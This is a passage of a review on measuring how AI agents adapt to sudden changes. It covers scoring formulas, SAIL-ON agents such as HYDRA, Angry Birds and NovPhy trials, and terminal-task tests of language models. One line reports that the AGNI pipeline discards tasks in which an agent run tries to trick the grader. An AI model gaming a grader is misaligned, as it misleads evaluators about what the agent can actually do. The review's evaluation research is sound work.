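The first two rows have the same name but different formulas. The version with the sum in the denominator comes from Pinto and colleagues (2022), and the plain ratio comes from Holder and colleagues (2025). An agent that matches the baseline's earlier performance scores 0.5 in the 2022 version, where scores cannot exceed 1, and 1 in the 2025 version, which has no upper limit. A published score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the agent matched the baseline's earlier performance or reached only half of it. For a single trial, a 2025 score of r converts to a 2022 score of r ÷ (1 + r), but this does not work for averages. If the ratio is 0 in one trial and 2 in another, the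 average ratio of 1 would convert to 0.5, but the 2022 scores for those trials are 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33.

Pinto and colleagues call the comparison with the baseline "asymptotic novelty reaction performance", because it uses the end of the trial, when learning should have leveled off. Holder and colleagues call the same quantity "performance task improvement" and also calculate it for the first 10% of changed instances and for all of them. For the first 10%, their version of novelty reaction performance is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 in the example. Pinto and colleagues call the measure of improvement over time "double-ended" novelty reaction performance. Some trials of language-model agents use subtraction instead of division, in a measure called the adaptation gap.

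The agent appears to have done badly with a score of 0.27 or 0.375, and well with a score of 0.80. Both assessments are right because each covers only part of the agent's performance.

**Novelty reaction performance** does not show whether the agent was still improving at the end or whether a better score was possible. It also compares the tested agent with the baseline's earlier score rather than its own. An agent whose average fell from 120 before the change to 80 after it would have lost a third of its performance, but the measure would show a full recovery if the baseline had averaged 80 before the change.

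The comparison with the baseline does not show the absolute level of performance. An agent that ends with 4 points against the baseline's 1 also gets 0.80. The score depends on the choice of baseline as well. If the baseline ended at 40 instead of 10, the tested agent's score would fall to 0.50 without any change in its behavior.

The measure of improvement does not show how high the agent's scores were at the start or end. An agent that scores 0 points at first and 1 point at the end gets a perfect 1.0. An agent that recovers fully on the first changed instance gets 0.5, as does one that drops to 5 points and stays there.

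Like regret, all of these measures count harm only if the underlying score includes it.

### Helpful, harmful and neutral changes

Some changes make a task easier. Pinto and colleagues sort changes by comparing the best performance anyone could reach after the change with the baseline's performance before it. A change is a bonus if the best possible performance is higher, a hazard if it is lower, and neutral if it is about the same. Balloch and colleagues similarly divide changes into shortcuts, barriers and deltas, but they use the length of the best solution instead of the score.

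Novelty reaction performance mixes the effect of the change with the quality of the agent's response. After a hazard, even a perfect agent scores below 0.5 in the 2022 version. After a bonus, an agent may score above 0.5 because the game has become easier. Agent A scored 0.52 on change 2, which was a bonus, but only 0.49 in the comparison with the baseline at the end, so it did slightly worse than a baseline that had no means of adapting. Agent B had a lower score, 0.48, on change 14, also a bonus, but it scored 0.65 in the comparison with the baseline, so it did much better than the baseline in the changed game.

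To sort a change correctly, an evaluator has to know the best possible result after it, which may be unknown in a complicated game. If that result is known, the evaluator can use a more informative measure, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the agent achieved. This is close to the regret of Boult and colleagues. In the worked example, if the best possible score after the change is 45, the agent achieved (40 − 10) ÷ (45 − 10) ≈ 86% of the possible improvement. If it is 80, the agent achieved (40 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) ≈ 43%. The measures in the table are the same in both cases.

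### Resilient agents that score as if they had adapted

Suppose a third agent averages 60 after the change, both in its first ten instances and in its last ten. It scores 60 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 0.86 against the baseline, better than the 0.80 of the agent that learned, and 0.5 for improvement. It would get the same scores whether it diagnosed the change immediately and revised its strategy, or revised nothing because its method never depended on the fact that changed. Pinto and colleagues concluded that Agent B had adapted as soon as change 18 occurred when it scored 0.57 against the baseline and 0.49 for improvement, but resilience would explain those scores equally well.

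A report that an agent detected a change doesn't show whether it adapted. Holder and colleagues say that in the SAIL-ON program, reaction performance did not depend directly on accurate detection. People can also adjust without being aware of a change. Gamage and colleagues had volunteers play levels in which a stronger upward air current required them to shift their aim slightly. Whether players reported the change made no difference to how well they adapted. By contrast, Agent A correctly detected change 15 in 84% of trials but scored 0.00 on all three of Pinto and colleagues' measures of recovery.

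Gamage and colleagues try to exclude resilience through task design. They pair each changed task with an unchanged one that has a different solution, so an agent that keeps doing what worked before will fail. This makes success better evidence of adaptation, but it also makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. They suggest separate trials for detection, in which the old solution still works after the change, but they did not include any.

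When the evaluator can control the agent, a simpler check is to switch off the agent's ability to learn or revise anything and repeat the same trials. If the score stays at 60, the agent was resilient. If it falls to the baseline's level, the recovery came from adaptation.

### When the baseline scores close to zero

The comparison with the baseline becomes unreliable when the baseline almost always fails after a change. If the baseline scores exactly 0, any agent that scores a single point gets 1.0, the same as an agent that plays perfectly. If both score 0, the formula divides zero by zero, so Pinto and colleagues set the result to 0 whenever the tested agent scores nothing. A tie at zero therefore gets the worst possible score, while any other tie gets 0.5. If half the trials are impossible for everyone and the two agents tie in the rest, the tested agent averages 0.25, which looks like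 a clear defeat.

This can make the published averages ambiguous. On change 15, a hazard, Agent B scored 0.12 for novelty reaction performance, 0.74 against the baseline and 0.50 for improvement. Pinto and colleagues conclude that it adapted but did not improve during the changed instances. The 0.74 could mean that Agent B finished each trial with almost three times the baseline's score. It could also mean that the baseline ended every trial at zero, while Agent B scored something in 37 of the 50 trials and nothing in the other 13. In that case, the convention would also set the improvement measure to 0 in those 13 trials, so an overall average of 0.50 would require an average of about 0.68 in the other 37, which is a considerable improvement.

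Ratios also make sense only when a score of zero means no performance at all. If every player got 100 extra points per instance, the comparison in the worked example would drop from 0.80 to 140 ÷ (110 + 140) = 0.56, even though nobody had played differently. If scores can be negative, the formulas may give values below 0 or above 1.

Gamage and colleagues avoid the division by reporting the share of tasks the agent solves, both at the end of the trial and across all changed instances. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how quickly the agent recovered. These numbers are easy to understand and stay meaningful even if every other agent fails, but they depend directly on how hard the change is.

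### Comparing results across changes

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on easy changes and 0.3 on hard ones. If 80% of the changes in a test are easy, its average is 0.78, and if only 20% are easy, it is 0.42. Averages allow a fair comparison between two agents that face the same changes, but averages from different tests are comparable only if the changes are about equally hard. There is no accepted way to establish in advance that they are. Researchers commonly use the baseline's loss of performance as a substitute, but it measures how hard the change is for one particular program.

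The best-supported attempt to measure how hard a change is to detect covers only a narrow class of changes. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) calculate this difficulty for Angry Birds objects that have a new physical property but look the same as before. For a given level, their software works out which objects a bird can hit, which others would then move, and whether that movement would reveal the change. For example, a change in friction shows only if an affected block slides. The software then combines two numbers. One is based on the share of reachable targets that would reveal nothing, and the other on how many shots a player would need if they always picked the most informative target.

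Researchers tested the method by making pigs fall more slowly, wood bounce more and stone harder to destroy. They sorted generated levels into easy, medium and hard, and had 20 people play a selection. For each change, the share of players who detected it was highest in the easy levels and lowest in the hard ones. Everyone noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones. As predicted, players also mostly needed more shots as the difficulty increased, but with the tougher stone they needed fewer in medium levels than in easy ones.

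This shows that one can predict the difficulty of detection without running any agent. But the method requires someone who knows exactly what has changed, and its reasoning about movement must be rebuilt for each new domain. It treats a doubled weight and a tripled weight as equally hard to detect. It also doesn't predict how hard it is to recover from a change.

### Complexity of the domain

A more general idea is to measure the complexity of the environment itself. Doctor and colleagues define complexity as a property of the space of possibilities, and difficulty as the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists regardless of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills and plans. They propose three kinds of measure.

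- **Dimensionality** is the size of the space, for example the number of possible states and actions.
- **Sparsity** is the rarity of successful paths through it. In a sparse domain, one wrong move can make the goal unreachable.
- **Heterogeneity** is the variety of information an agent needs, for example when the same action has different effects in different states.

In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) keep this scheme, with "diversity" as the third measure, and apply it to several case studies. They hope it will let researchers predict how hard a novelty is to detect, characterize and adapt to.

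The connection between complexity and difficulty is uncertain. Doctor and colleagues give the example of adding a boulder to a maze. The boulder is a new kind of object, so it makes the environment more complex, but if it blocks a wrong path, the maze is easier to solve. A city street is far more complex than a chessboard, but driving forward one yard is easier than beating a strong chess player. They leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder, or only harder on average.

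One can also measure a domain's complexity by how simple an agent can be and still perform well in it. *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* (Pereyda and Holder, 2022) proposes a theory for comparing domains and approximates it with a population of neural networks. Doctor and colleagues explain that the approach finds the simplest agent that reaches each level of performance, then adds up these agents' complexities. To illustrate it with CartPole, a pole-balancing task, they trained neural networks of different depths under one value of gravity, tested them under another, and recorded how many layers a network needed to keep the pole up. Stronger gravity required more layers, while weaker gravity made less difference.

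The number of layers measures difficulty for only one family of neural networks, since the non-adapting CartPole program of Boult and colleagues coped with a wide range of gravity values. It also can't predict difficulty, because someone must first train and test the networks under the changed conditions. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, use the complexity and similarity of domains for a different purpose, to measure a system's intelligence across several domains.

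### How much of the agent's model has to change

Instead of the environment, Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, looks at the agent's model of it. The proposal is that a change is harder to adapt to if the agent has to rewrite more of its model. It builds on Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty, which can be written as

K(new solution | old solution) ÷ K(new solution).

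Here K(new solution) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a good strategy for the changed task. K(new solution | old solution) is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the old strategy. The result is close to 0 if the old strategy already works and close to 1 if it doesn't help at all.

No general procedure can calculate K, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Representation edit distance replaces K with a measure that can be calculated. The evaluator takes compressed descriptions of the agent's model before and after it has adapted, measures the size of the edits needed to turn the first into the second, and divides by the length of the second. If the second description takes 2,000 bits and the edits take 100, the distance is 0.05. Alspector suggests that the size of the edits could be measured as the difference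 in length between the two descriptions. That method would miss some changes, since replacing a rule with a different one of equal length gives a distance of zero.

Alspector offers only hypothetical examples and leaves experimental tests to future work. The measure also depends on how an agent stores its knowledge. If a door now opens with the yellow key instead of the blue one, an agent that uses a list of rules needs to change only one word, while a neural network may need to change thousands of numerical weights.

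A more serious problem is that the size of a correction does not determine how hard it is to find. After Balloch and colleagues changed which key opened a door, their learning agent needed a long period of retraining, although someone who knew which word to change could have made the correction at once. The agent first had to discover that the key was the problem. That discovery depends on what the agent tries and what evidence it encounters, which edit distance does not measure.

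## Blind trials of purpose-built agents in games and simulators

The SAIL-ON program ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten agent teams and six evaluation teams separated by a firewall. The evaluation teams built novelty generators for interactive domains (Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and VizDoom) and for perceptual domains, in which a program recognizes images or activities. Each of the three major evaluations added more types of change and more domains, and the last required all eight types in four domains.

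Holder and colleagues describe the program's lessons but do not fully review its results. The numbers below come from papers on individual agents and test environments, often written by the people who built those agents or environments. The papers cover different agents, domains and changes, so their scores cannot be used to rank the ten teams. Most of the results also predate 2025 and describe earlier technology.

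### How HYDRA repairs its model of the world

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) built HYDRA, one of the best-documented designs, at the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, and describe it in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. HYDRA relies on an explicit model of the world, written in a planning language called PDDL+. The model has separate entries for the agent's own actions, for sudden events such as a bird hitting a block, and for gradual processes such as a bird's flight. Gravity is therefore a single number that the agent can change without altering the rest of the model.

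In Angry Birds, HYDRA works as follows.

1. **Describe the scene.** HYDRA combines what it observes, such as the positions of the pigs, with assumptions about what it cannot observe. For example, it assumes that gravity is 9.8 and that a pig has 10 life points.
2. **Plan and predict.** It chooses a pig to shoot at, and a planner searches for a shot that should kill it. The model also predicts where the objects will be at each step.
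3. **Compare.** HYDRA takes the shot, records what happens and measures how far the result departs from the prediction.
4. **Repair.** If the difference exceeds a threshold, HYDRA changes a number in its model by a fixed amount and recalculates the prediction for the shot it has already taken. It looks for changes that bring the prediction closer to what happened, and stops when the difference falls below the threshold.
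5. **Replan.** It plans its next shots with the repaired model.

The difference in step 3 is called the inconsistency score. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, give a formula for it, which for a single agent can be written as

C = sum over all steps i of γⁱ × (distance between the observed and the expected state at step i),

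where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. An early error makes everything after it diverge, so later differences add less information. Suppose γ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and a bird is 0, 1 and 3 units away from its predicted position at steps 0, 1 and 2. The score is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33, so HYDRA looks for a repair. If a higher value for gravity reduces the errors to 0, 0.2 and 0.5 units, the score falls to about 0.59 and the search ends. The search favors repairs that change one thing a lot over those that change many things a little.

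HYDRA also checks for objects it cannot classify confidently and for drops in its own performance. These checks can detect changes that do not produce a wrong prediction.

This design needs few observations, and people can read the resulting repair. But HYDRA can only repair quantities that its model contains, and in practice its developers choose which ones the search may alter. If a steady wind starts and the model has no variable for wind, HYDRA might compensate by changing the launch speed, which would work until the wind changed direction. The developers therefore still have to anticipate what kind of thing might change, although not the particular change.

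Mohan and colleagues also assume that a trial contains at most one change, which starts between episodes and lasts for the rest of the trial. They borrow this assumption from fault diagnosis, where two independent faults are much less likely than one. If each of two parts has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But changes in nature often have a common cause. Langley's underwater vehicle meets rising water and corrosive chemistry together because both come from the same volcanic vent.

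Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in Angry Birds, a Minecraft task and a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions. They report that it adapts to certain types of change after few interactions. The agent's own goal stayed the same in all three environments.

### Learning new actions and weighing explanations

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes an agent designed for the Minecraft task of building a pogo stick. The agent combines a planner that uses explicit facts and rules with neural networks that learn from examples. It can add facts to its knowledge and learn new ways of acting, whereas HYDRA mostly adjusts numbers.

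The agent checks whether each action has the expected effects. If only some of them occur, it corrects its description of the action and replans. If none occur, it considers whether the action now has an extra requirement, tries other known actions for unexpected effects, and can use reinforcement learning to find a new way to get the result. When no plan exists, for example because the crafting table has disappeared, the agent explores other rooms, opens the safe or approaches the traders. To avoid wasting time on harmless changes, it mostly investigates those that block its task.

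The evaluation used 288 changes, of which 216 were known to the developers while they built the agent and 72 were hidden from them. Each change appeared in three trials of 50 episodes, with 5 to 20 unchanged episodes at the start. Goel and colleagues report that the complete agent finished tasks efficiently despite hidden changes. Their tests of single components show more clearly where such an agent can fail.

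- **The vision component** flags images that a neural network, trained on normal scenes, cannot reproduce well. In 1,500 episodes designed by an outside team, it flagged 84.9% of the changed episodes but also 29.5% of the normal ones. A trial had about 15 normal episodes, so if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching the change without a false alarm would be 0.705¹⁵, or about 0.5%. The developers had set its threshold on changes they knew, with the aim of avoiding false alarms.
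- **The component that models other characters** predicts their actions and reports unlikely ones. On seven changes that the evaluators had shared with the developers, it correctly detected 65% of trials and raised false alarms in 3%. It did worse on changes that become visible only when the agent interacts with the character.
- **The component that learns new actions** helped with all four changes on which the team tested it. Without it, the agent completed the task in between 0% and 5% of attempts. With it, the figures were 10%, 21%, 21% and 59%. The team had designed these changes itself, in its own simpler test environment.

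The last component comes closest to improvisation, because the agent finds a way of acting that nobody gave it. The agent still failed in most attempts on three of the four changes.

Coltrane, from Charles River Analytics, puts more emphasis on uncertainty. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) want an agent to recognize a change immediately and work out its nature from very few observations. The company's chief scientist explains in its *Open-World AI* that Coltrane represents its knowledge as probabilities, so it does not have to treat any one explanation as certain.

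For example, suppose a Monopoly agent starts with a 1% belief that a die is loaded to roll a six half the time. A six is three times as likely from this die as from a fair one. Five sixes in a row raise the odds that the die is loaded from 1:99 to 243:99, which is a probability of 71%. The agent can then start to plan for a loaded die while allowing that the sixes may have been luck.

Coltrane describes possible changes as small programs and looks for the smallest alteration to its model that explains its observations. It then searches through simulated future moves and adjusts the rules of thumb that guide this search, since its old strategy may not suit the changed game. Its developers tested it on changes to Monopoly and VizDoom, but Holder and colleagues do not give scores.

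### The 2021 Angry Birds competition

In *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues describe an Angry Birds test environment and a public competition that used it. They give agents an exact list of the objects on the screen as well as a picture, to keep the test focused on physics. They published 12 sample changes for practice and kept the six competition changes secret.

Two of the secret changes introduced new kinds of object: an egg that subtracted 10,000 points when hit and a bird that slid along the ground. Two altered familiar objects by making pigs red and giving the red bird a stronger launch. The last two altered the game's presentation by turning it upside down and swapping its colors. Each of the six agents played ten trials per change and ten without any change, or about 3,500 levels per agent. A trial with a change had up to 10 unchanged levels followed by 40 changed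 ones.

The table gives each agent's points on changed levels, in millions. An agent received no points for a level it did not solve.

| Agent | Correctly detected trials | All changes | New objects | Altered objects | Altered presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 49.7 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 41.2 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 37.8 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
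| BamBirds | 6% | 36.2 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 28.4 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Shiro | 5% | 19.5 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

CIMARRON, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, won on points. HYDRA detected the change in the most trials but needed almost 10 changed levels to do so. OpenMIND needed only 1.5 and won the detection award, which combined accuracy and speed, but it came fifth on points.

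BamBirds detected almost none of the changes, but it had the highest score on new objects. On altered objects, it earned only 40% as many points as CIMARRON. An agent that keeps playing as before can do well if its usual shots still work, but it does badly when the same pull on the slingshot sends a bird somewhere else.

The scores do not show how much any agent adapted, because a strong player would outscore a weak one even if neither adapted. BamBirds, for example, had already won the ordinary Angry Birds competition in 2019. Separating playing skill from adaptation would require each agent's results on comparable unchanged levels, which Xue and colleagues do not include in their results tables.

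### People and programs in NovPhy

NovPhy, the later set of Angry Birds tests by Gamage and colleagues, has eight changes, one for each type in the novelty hierarchy. It applies each change to five physical situations: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, and making objects roll, fall or slide. Old solutions stop working after the change.

Eleven programs played 40 trials of each of the 40 combinations, with 40 changed tasks per trial. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, each played 10 trials with only four changed tasks. The table shows results for people and some of the programs, averaged over the eight changes. "Solved at the end" covers the second half of the changed tasks.

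| Player | Correctly detected trials | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 84% |
| Relational Adapt | Told of the change | 44% |
| DQN Adapt | Told of the change | 44% |
| DQN Online | Told of the change | 19% |
| DQN Offline | Told of the change | 15% |
| Datalab | 45% | 10% |
| Random Agent | 28% | 2% |

The DQN agents use a neural network that estimates the value of each possible shot. The offline version never learns during a trial, the online version keeps training, and the "Adapt" version has an extra component for handling novelty. The Relational agents use a different network. Datalab follows strategies its developers wrote by hand.

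The volunteers usually noticed a change on the first changed task. Their lead is more impressive because the learning programs had ten times as many changed tasks to practice on, and the evaluators signaled the change to them. But the volunteers also had a lifetime of experience with falling and rolling objects, while the DQN agents had trained only on the unchanged version of the task.

The programs beat people on only one type of change, in which round wooden objects became magnetic. At the end, DQN Adapt solved 75% of these tasks and Relational Adapt 72%, compared with 69% for people. Both programs still learned more slowly than people, since neither had reached the human level after four tasks.

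Nearly every program failed under two other changes. When the slingshot moved to the right side of the screen, people solved 97% of the tasks at the end and no program solved any. When gravity pointed upward, people solved 92% and no program solved more than 3%. Gamage and colleagues explain that the Adapt agents aimed with a ready-made trajectory calculator, which they could not alter. It was built for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, so learning which target to hit could not help. The Random Agent, which did not use the calculator, did best among the programs under inverted gravity.

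HYDRA has the same kind of limit, since it can repair only the parts of its model that its developers made repairable. An agent may adapt well to changes that break assumptions it can revise and be unable to adapt to others.

### HYDRA in military simulators

Chao and colleagues tested HYDRA on missions in which aircraft must destroy a radar station without being shot down. They used two simulators, one more realistic and much more random than the other. Each campaign had 20 battles, and a change took effect from a randomly chosen battle onward. The baseline agent used the same planning model but could neither detect changes nor repair the model.

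In the more realistic simulator, both agents had the following results after the change.

| Change | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survived, baseline | Aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reach farther | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

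HYDRA did better in almost every respect, but against longer-range missiles it mostly saved aircraft without completing the mission. It destroyed the target in 9% of battles, compared with 100% in the simpler simulator after the same type of change. An agent that recovers in a simple simulator may therefore not recover in a more complex one.

Repair also had a drawback. Before any change had occurred, the baseline destroyed the target in every battle of both the missile and the hard-target campaigns, while HYDRA did so in only 78% and 83% of battles, with false-alarm rates of 22% and 17%. HYDRA's success and false-alarm rates add up to 100% in each campaign, so the false alarms probably occurred in the battles it failed. Either HYDRA damaged a correct model by repairing it, or random failures led it to suspect a change.

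A fourth change tested something close to safe failure. A site that the aircraft must not hit was placed so near the target that an attack would destroy both. After the first battle, the agent received a news report of the damage. The baseline kept destroying the site in every battle, while HYDRA did so in only 5% because it called off later missions. This was the right response, but the developers had decided in advance that the agent should abort in this situation. The result is evidence that HYDRA applied a safety rule at the right time, but it gives little indication of what HYDRA would do without one.

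The developers had also prepared for the other changes. They let HYDRA alter five things in its model: bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, the presence of protected sites near a target, the range of enemy missiles and the toughness of enemy targets. Four of these correspond directly to the four changes in the realistic simulator. HYDRA still had to work out which repair was needed and how large it should be. That is useful, but much easier than dealing with a change its model could not represent.

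### Learning agents and teams that change

In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a dissertation completed in December 2024 and published in 2025, Balloch argues that reinforcement-learning agents adapt faster if they explore well and keep the knowledge that a change has not affected.

Balloch compared eleven exploration methods in environments such as NovGrid, the set of changeable grid worlds. In one experiment, the agents trained for five million steps before a different key began to open the door. Methods that added randomness or encouraged varied behavior adapted best across the changes. NoisyNets, which did well, adds random noise to the agent's neural network so that its actions vary. When lava became safe to walk on, some agents found the shortcut across it and exceeded their earlier performance, while others never found it.

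Balloch built WorldCloner to study how agents preserve knowledge. Its model of the world is a set of explicit rules, and its strategy is stored in a neural network. When a rule makes a wrong prediction, the agent changes that rule and then practices in a simulation based on the revised rules. Balloch compared WorldCloner with methods including PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, and DreamerV2, whose world model is a neural network.

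- When the key changed, DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO.
- When lava became safe, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut.
- When lava became harmful, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner recovered equally fast, and PPO did not regain full performance.

These results average only three runs, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that explicit rules help most when the old strategy still works and nothing forces the agent to look for a better one. In another of Balloch's experiments, agents had ten million steps to adapt to a new task, whereas HYDRA usually needed a single battle to find a repair. But HYDRA started with a detailed model that people had written.

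*Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for teams of agents that a different research community organized. In MOASEI, team members or tasks can appear and disappear while the agents work. Eleven teams registered, but only four submitted an entry, three for fighting wildfires and one for defending a computer network. Nobody entered the ride-sharing track.

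The organizers ran each wildfire entry 256 times in each of three situations that they had withheld from the teams. The two winners, from the University of Tehran and a team called Markov Mayhem, used neural networks. Their scores did not differ significantly from each other or from that of a simple rule of always fighting the smallest fire. The rule does not adapt, but it works whenever there is a fire to fight, so it is another example of resilience.

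MOASEI tests a milder kind of openness than SAIL-ON did. Entrants had the environment's code and knew from the published rules that fires would spread and firefighters would run out of supplies, so only the exact situations were new to their agents.

### How far the published results support SAIL-ON's lessons

In their overview of the program, Holder and colleagues report that good performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, that characterizing the change did not significantly help agents adapt, and that some agents coped without adapting. The overview does not give the scores behind these findings, but the papers described above allow a partial check.

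The Angry Birds competition fits the lesson that an agent need not report a change to do well after it. The six agents' rankings by detection award score and by points have a correlation of only 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is weak evidence because there are only six agents. BamBirds is a clearer example.

But the lesson applies to comparisons between agents and may not hold for an individual agent, because some agents depend on detection to recover. HYDRA, for example, repairs its model only after detecting a mismatch, so it keeps the wrong model if it misses a change. In some NovPhy tasks, such as those in which an upward air current began to push downward, human players who took longer to notice the change also tended to do worse.

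In the military study, HYDRA adapted to one change despite characterizing it wrongly. In the simpler simulator, Chao and colleagues introduced advanced enemy jets, which shot down aircraft flying the usual route. HYDRA concluded that the enemy's ground missiles had a longer range, so it planned a wider route around them. That route also happened to avoid the jets, and HYDRA destroyed the target.

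An agent can make the same kind of lucky mistake in Angry Birds. A bird's path depends on gravity divided by the square of its launch speed, so a launch that is 10% slower produces the same curve as gravity that is 23% stronger. An agent that mistook a weak slingshot for stronger gravity would still aim correctly. The error would matter only when the agent had to predict something else, such as how fast a tower of blocks would fall. Likewise, HYDRA's mistake about the missiles would become dangerous if the jets moved to another part of the map.

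The lesson about characterization therefore seems right for short trials with a single change, but riskier to apply to an agent that has to keep working. It also depends on what characterization means. In the final phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to name the type of a change, and knowing that a change is an "event" does not help a pilot avoid a jet. By contrast, every repair that HYDRA makes is an account of what has changed, and the agent cannot adapt without one. The scores from SAIL-ON's final phase would be the most direct evidence, but the overview does not include them.

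NovPhy provides the clearest evidence that agents can cope without adapting, because it tested the same agent with learning switched off (DQN Offline) and on (DQN Online). When only an object's color changed, DQN Offline solved 65% of the tasks at the end and DQN Online solved 66%, so nearly all of that success was resilience. When a storm began after the first shot, DQN Offline solved 27% and DQN Online solved 21%, so continued learning did not help and may have hurt.

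### Whether current language models have taken these tests

None of the SAIL-ON agents described here was a language-model agent like those in use today. The closest case is team BIT Student's MOASEI wildfire entry, which relied on a large language model and received an honorable mention behind the two winners. In two of the three situations, it fought fires significantly less often than the other entries.

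Singh and colleagues cite the HYDRA work but test language-model agents on command-line tasks instead of these games. The human lead in NovPhy therefore applies to programs from the early 2020s and should not be taken as a limit on current models. Those models have since learned to solve the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. However, a player in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that it has to discover the rules, whereas an agent in a SAIL-ON trial starts with rules it already knows and has good reason to trust.

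## Trials of language-model agents in altered environments

An agent in a SAIL-ON trial had learned one game and its normal rules before the change was introduced. A language-model agent gets its assumptions from the text and practice tasks in its training, so an evaluator must identify an assumption before designing a change that breaks it. Singh and colleagues identify these assumptions from successful runs. Their software pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), alters tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer.

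### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer with its files and programs, and a grader script that checks the result. AGNI alters only the computer. The language model GPT-5.5 fills every role in the pipeline.

1. **Run the original task.** GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. **Extract the assumptions.** An analyzer reads the runs and a reference solution, and lists what the strategy relied on. The assumptions concern what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do and how the computer responds.
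3. **Propose changes.** The pipeline writes five possible changes for each relevant kind of assumption. It removes near-duplicates and favors changes that are easy to build and likely to alter the agent's behavior.
4. **Build the altered task.** The pipeline modifies the computer and writes a new reference solution. It keeps the task only if the new solution passes and the old one fails.
5. **Attempt the altered task.** GPT-5.5 tries eight more times and must succeed at least once. AGNI discards the task if any successful run shows no adaptation, or if any run tries to trick the grader.

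One task asks the agent to count the log-file lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The usual strategy is to search for each word, which assumes the files use UTF-8, the most common way to store text. AGNI stored the same text as UTF-16, which adds a zero byte to each of these letters. The search then finds nothing and gives no error message. In one run, the small model GPT-5.4-mini doubted the result, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also doubted the zero counts, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words did not occur.

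The procedure differs from a SAIL-ON trial in two ways. The change is already in place when the agent starts, so it never works on the unaltered computer first. Nobody asks the agent to report a change, so the study measures adaptation but not false alarms.

### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks. The pairs came from three collections of terminal tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each version five times. The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones. The table shows both rates in percent.

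| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
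| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, with average gaps of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Few of the successes on these tasks came from resilience. Agents used the changed component in 91% to 99% of runs on altered tasks, and no more than 2.7% of any model's successful runs avoided it.

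Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored about 12 points below both on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also swapped ranks, although a difference of 6 or 7 points on 140 tasks is less reliable. The comparison isn't entirely even because the models' reasoning settings differed. For example, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini ran at high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without a separate reasoning step.

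The gap is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that scores low on the original tasks can't fall by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 has a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14 points versus 29) but lost a larger share of its successes (two-thirds versus 39%).

### From noticing a change to finding its cause

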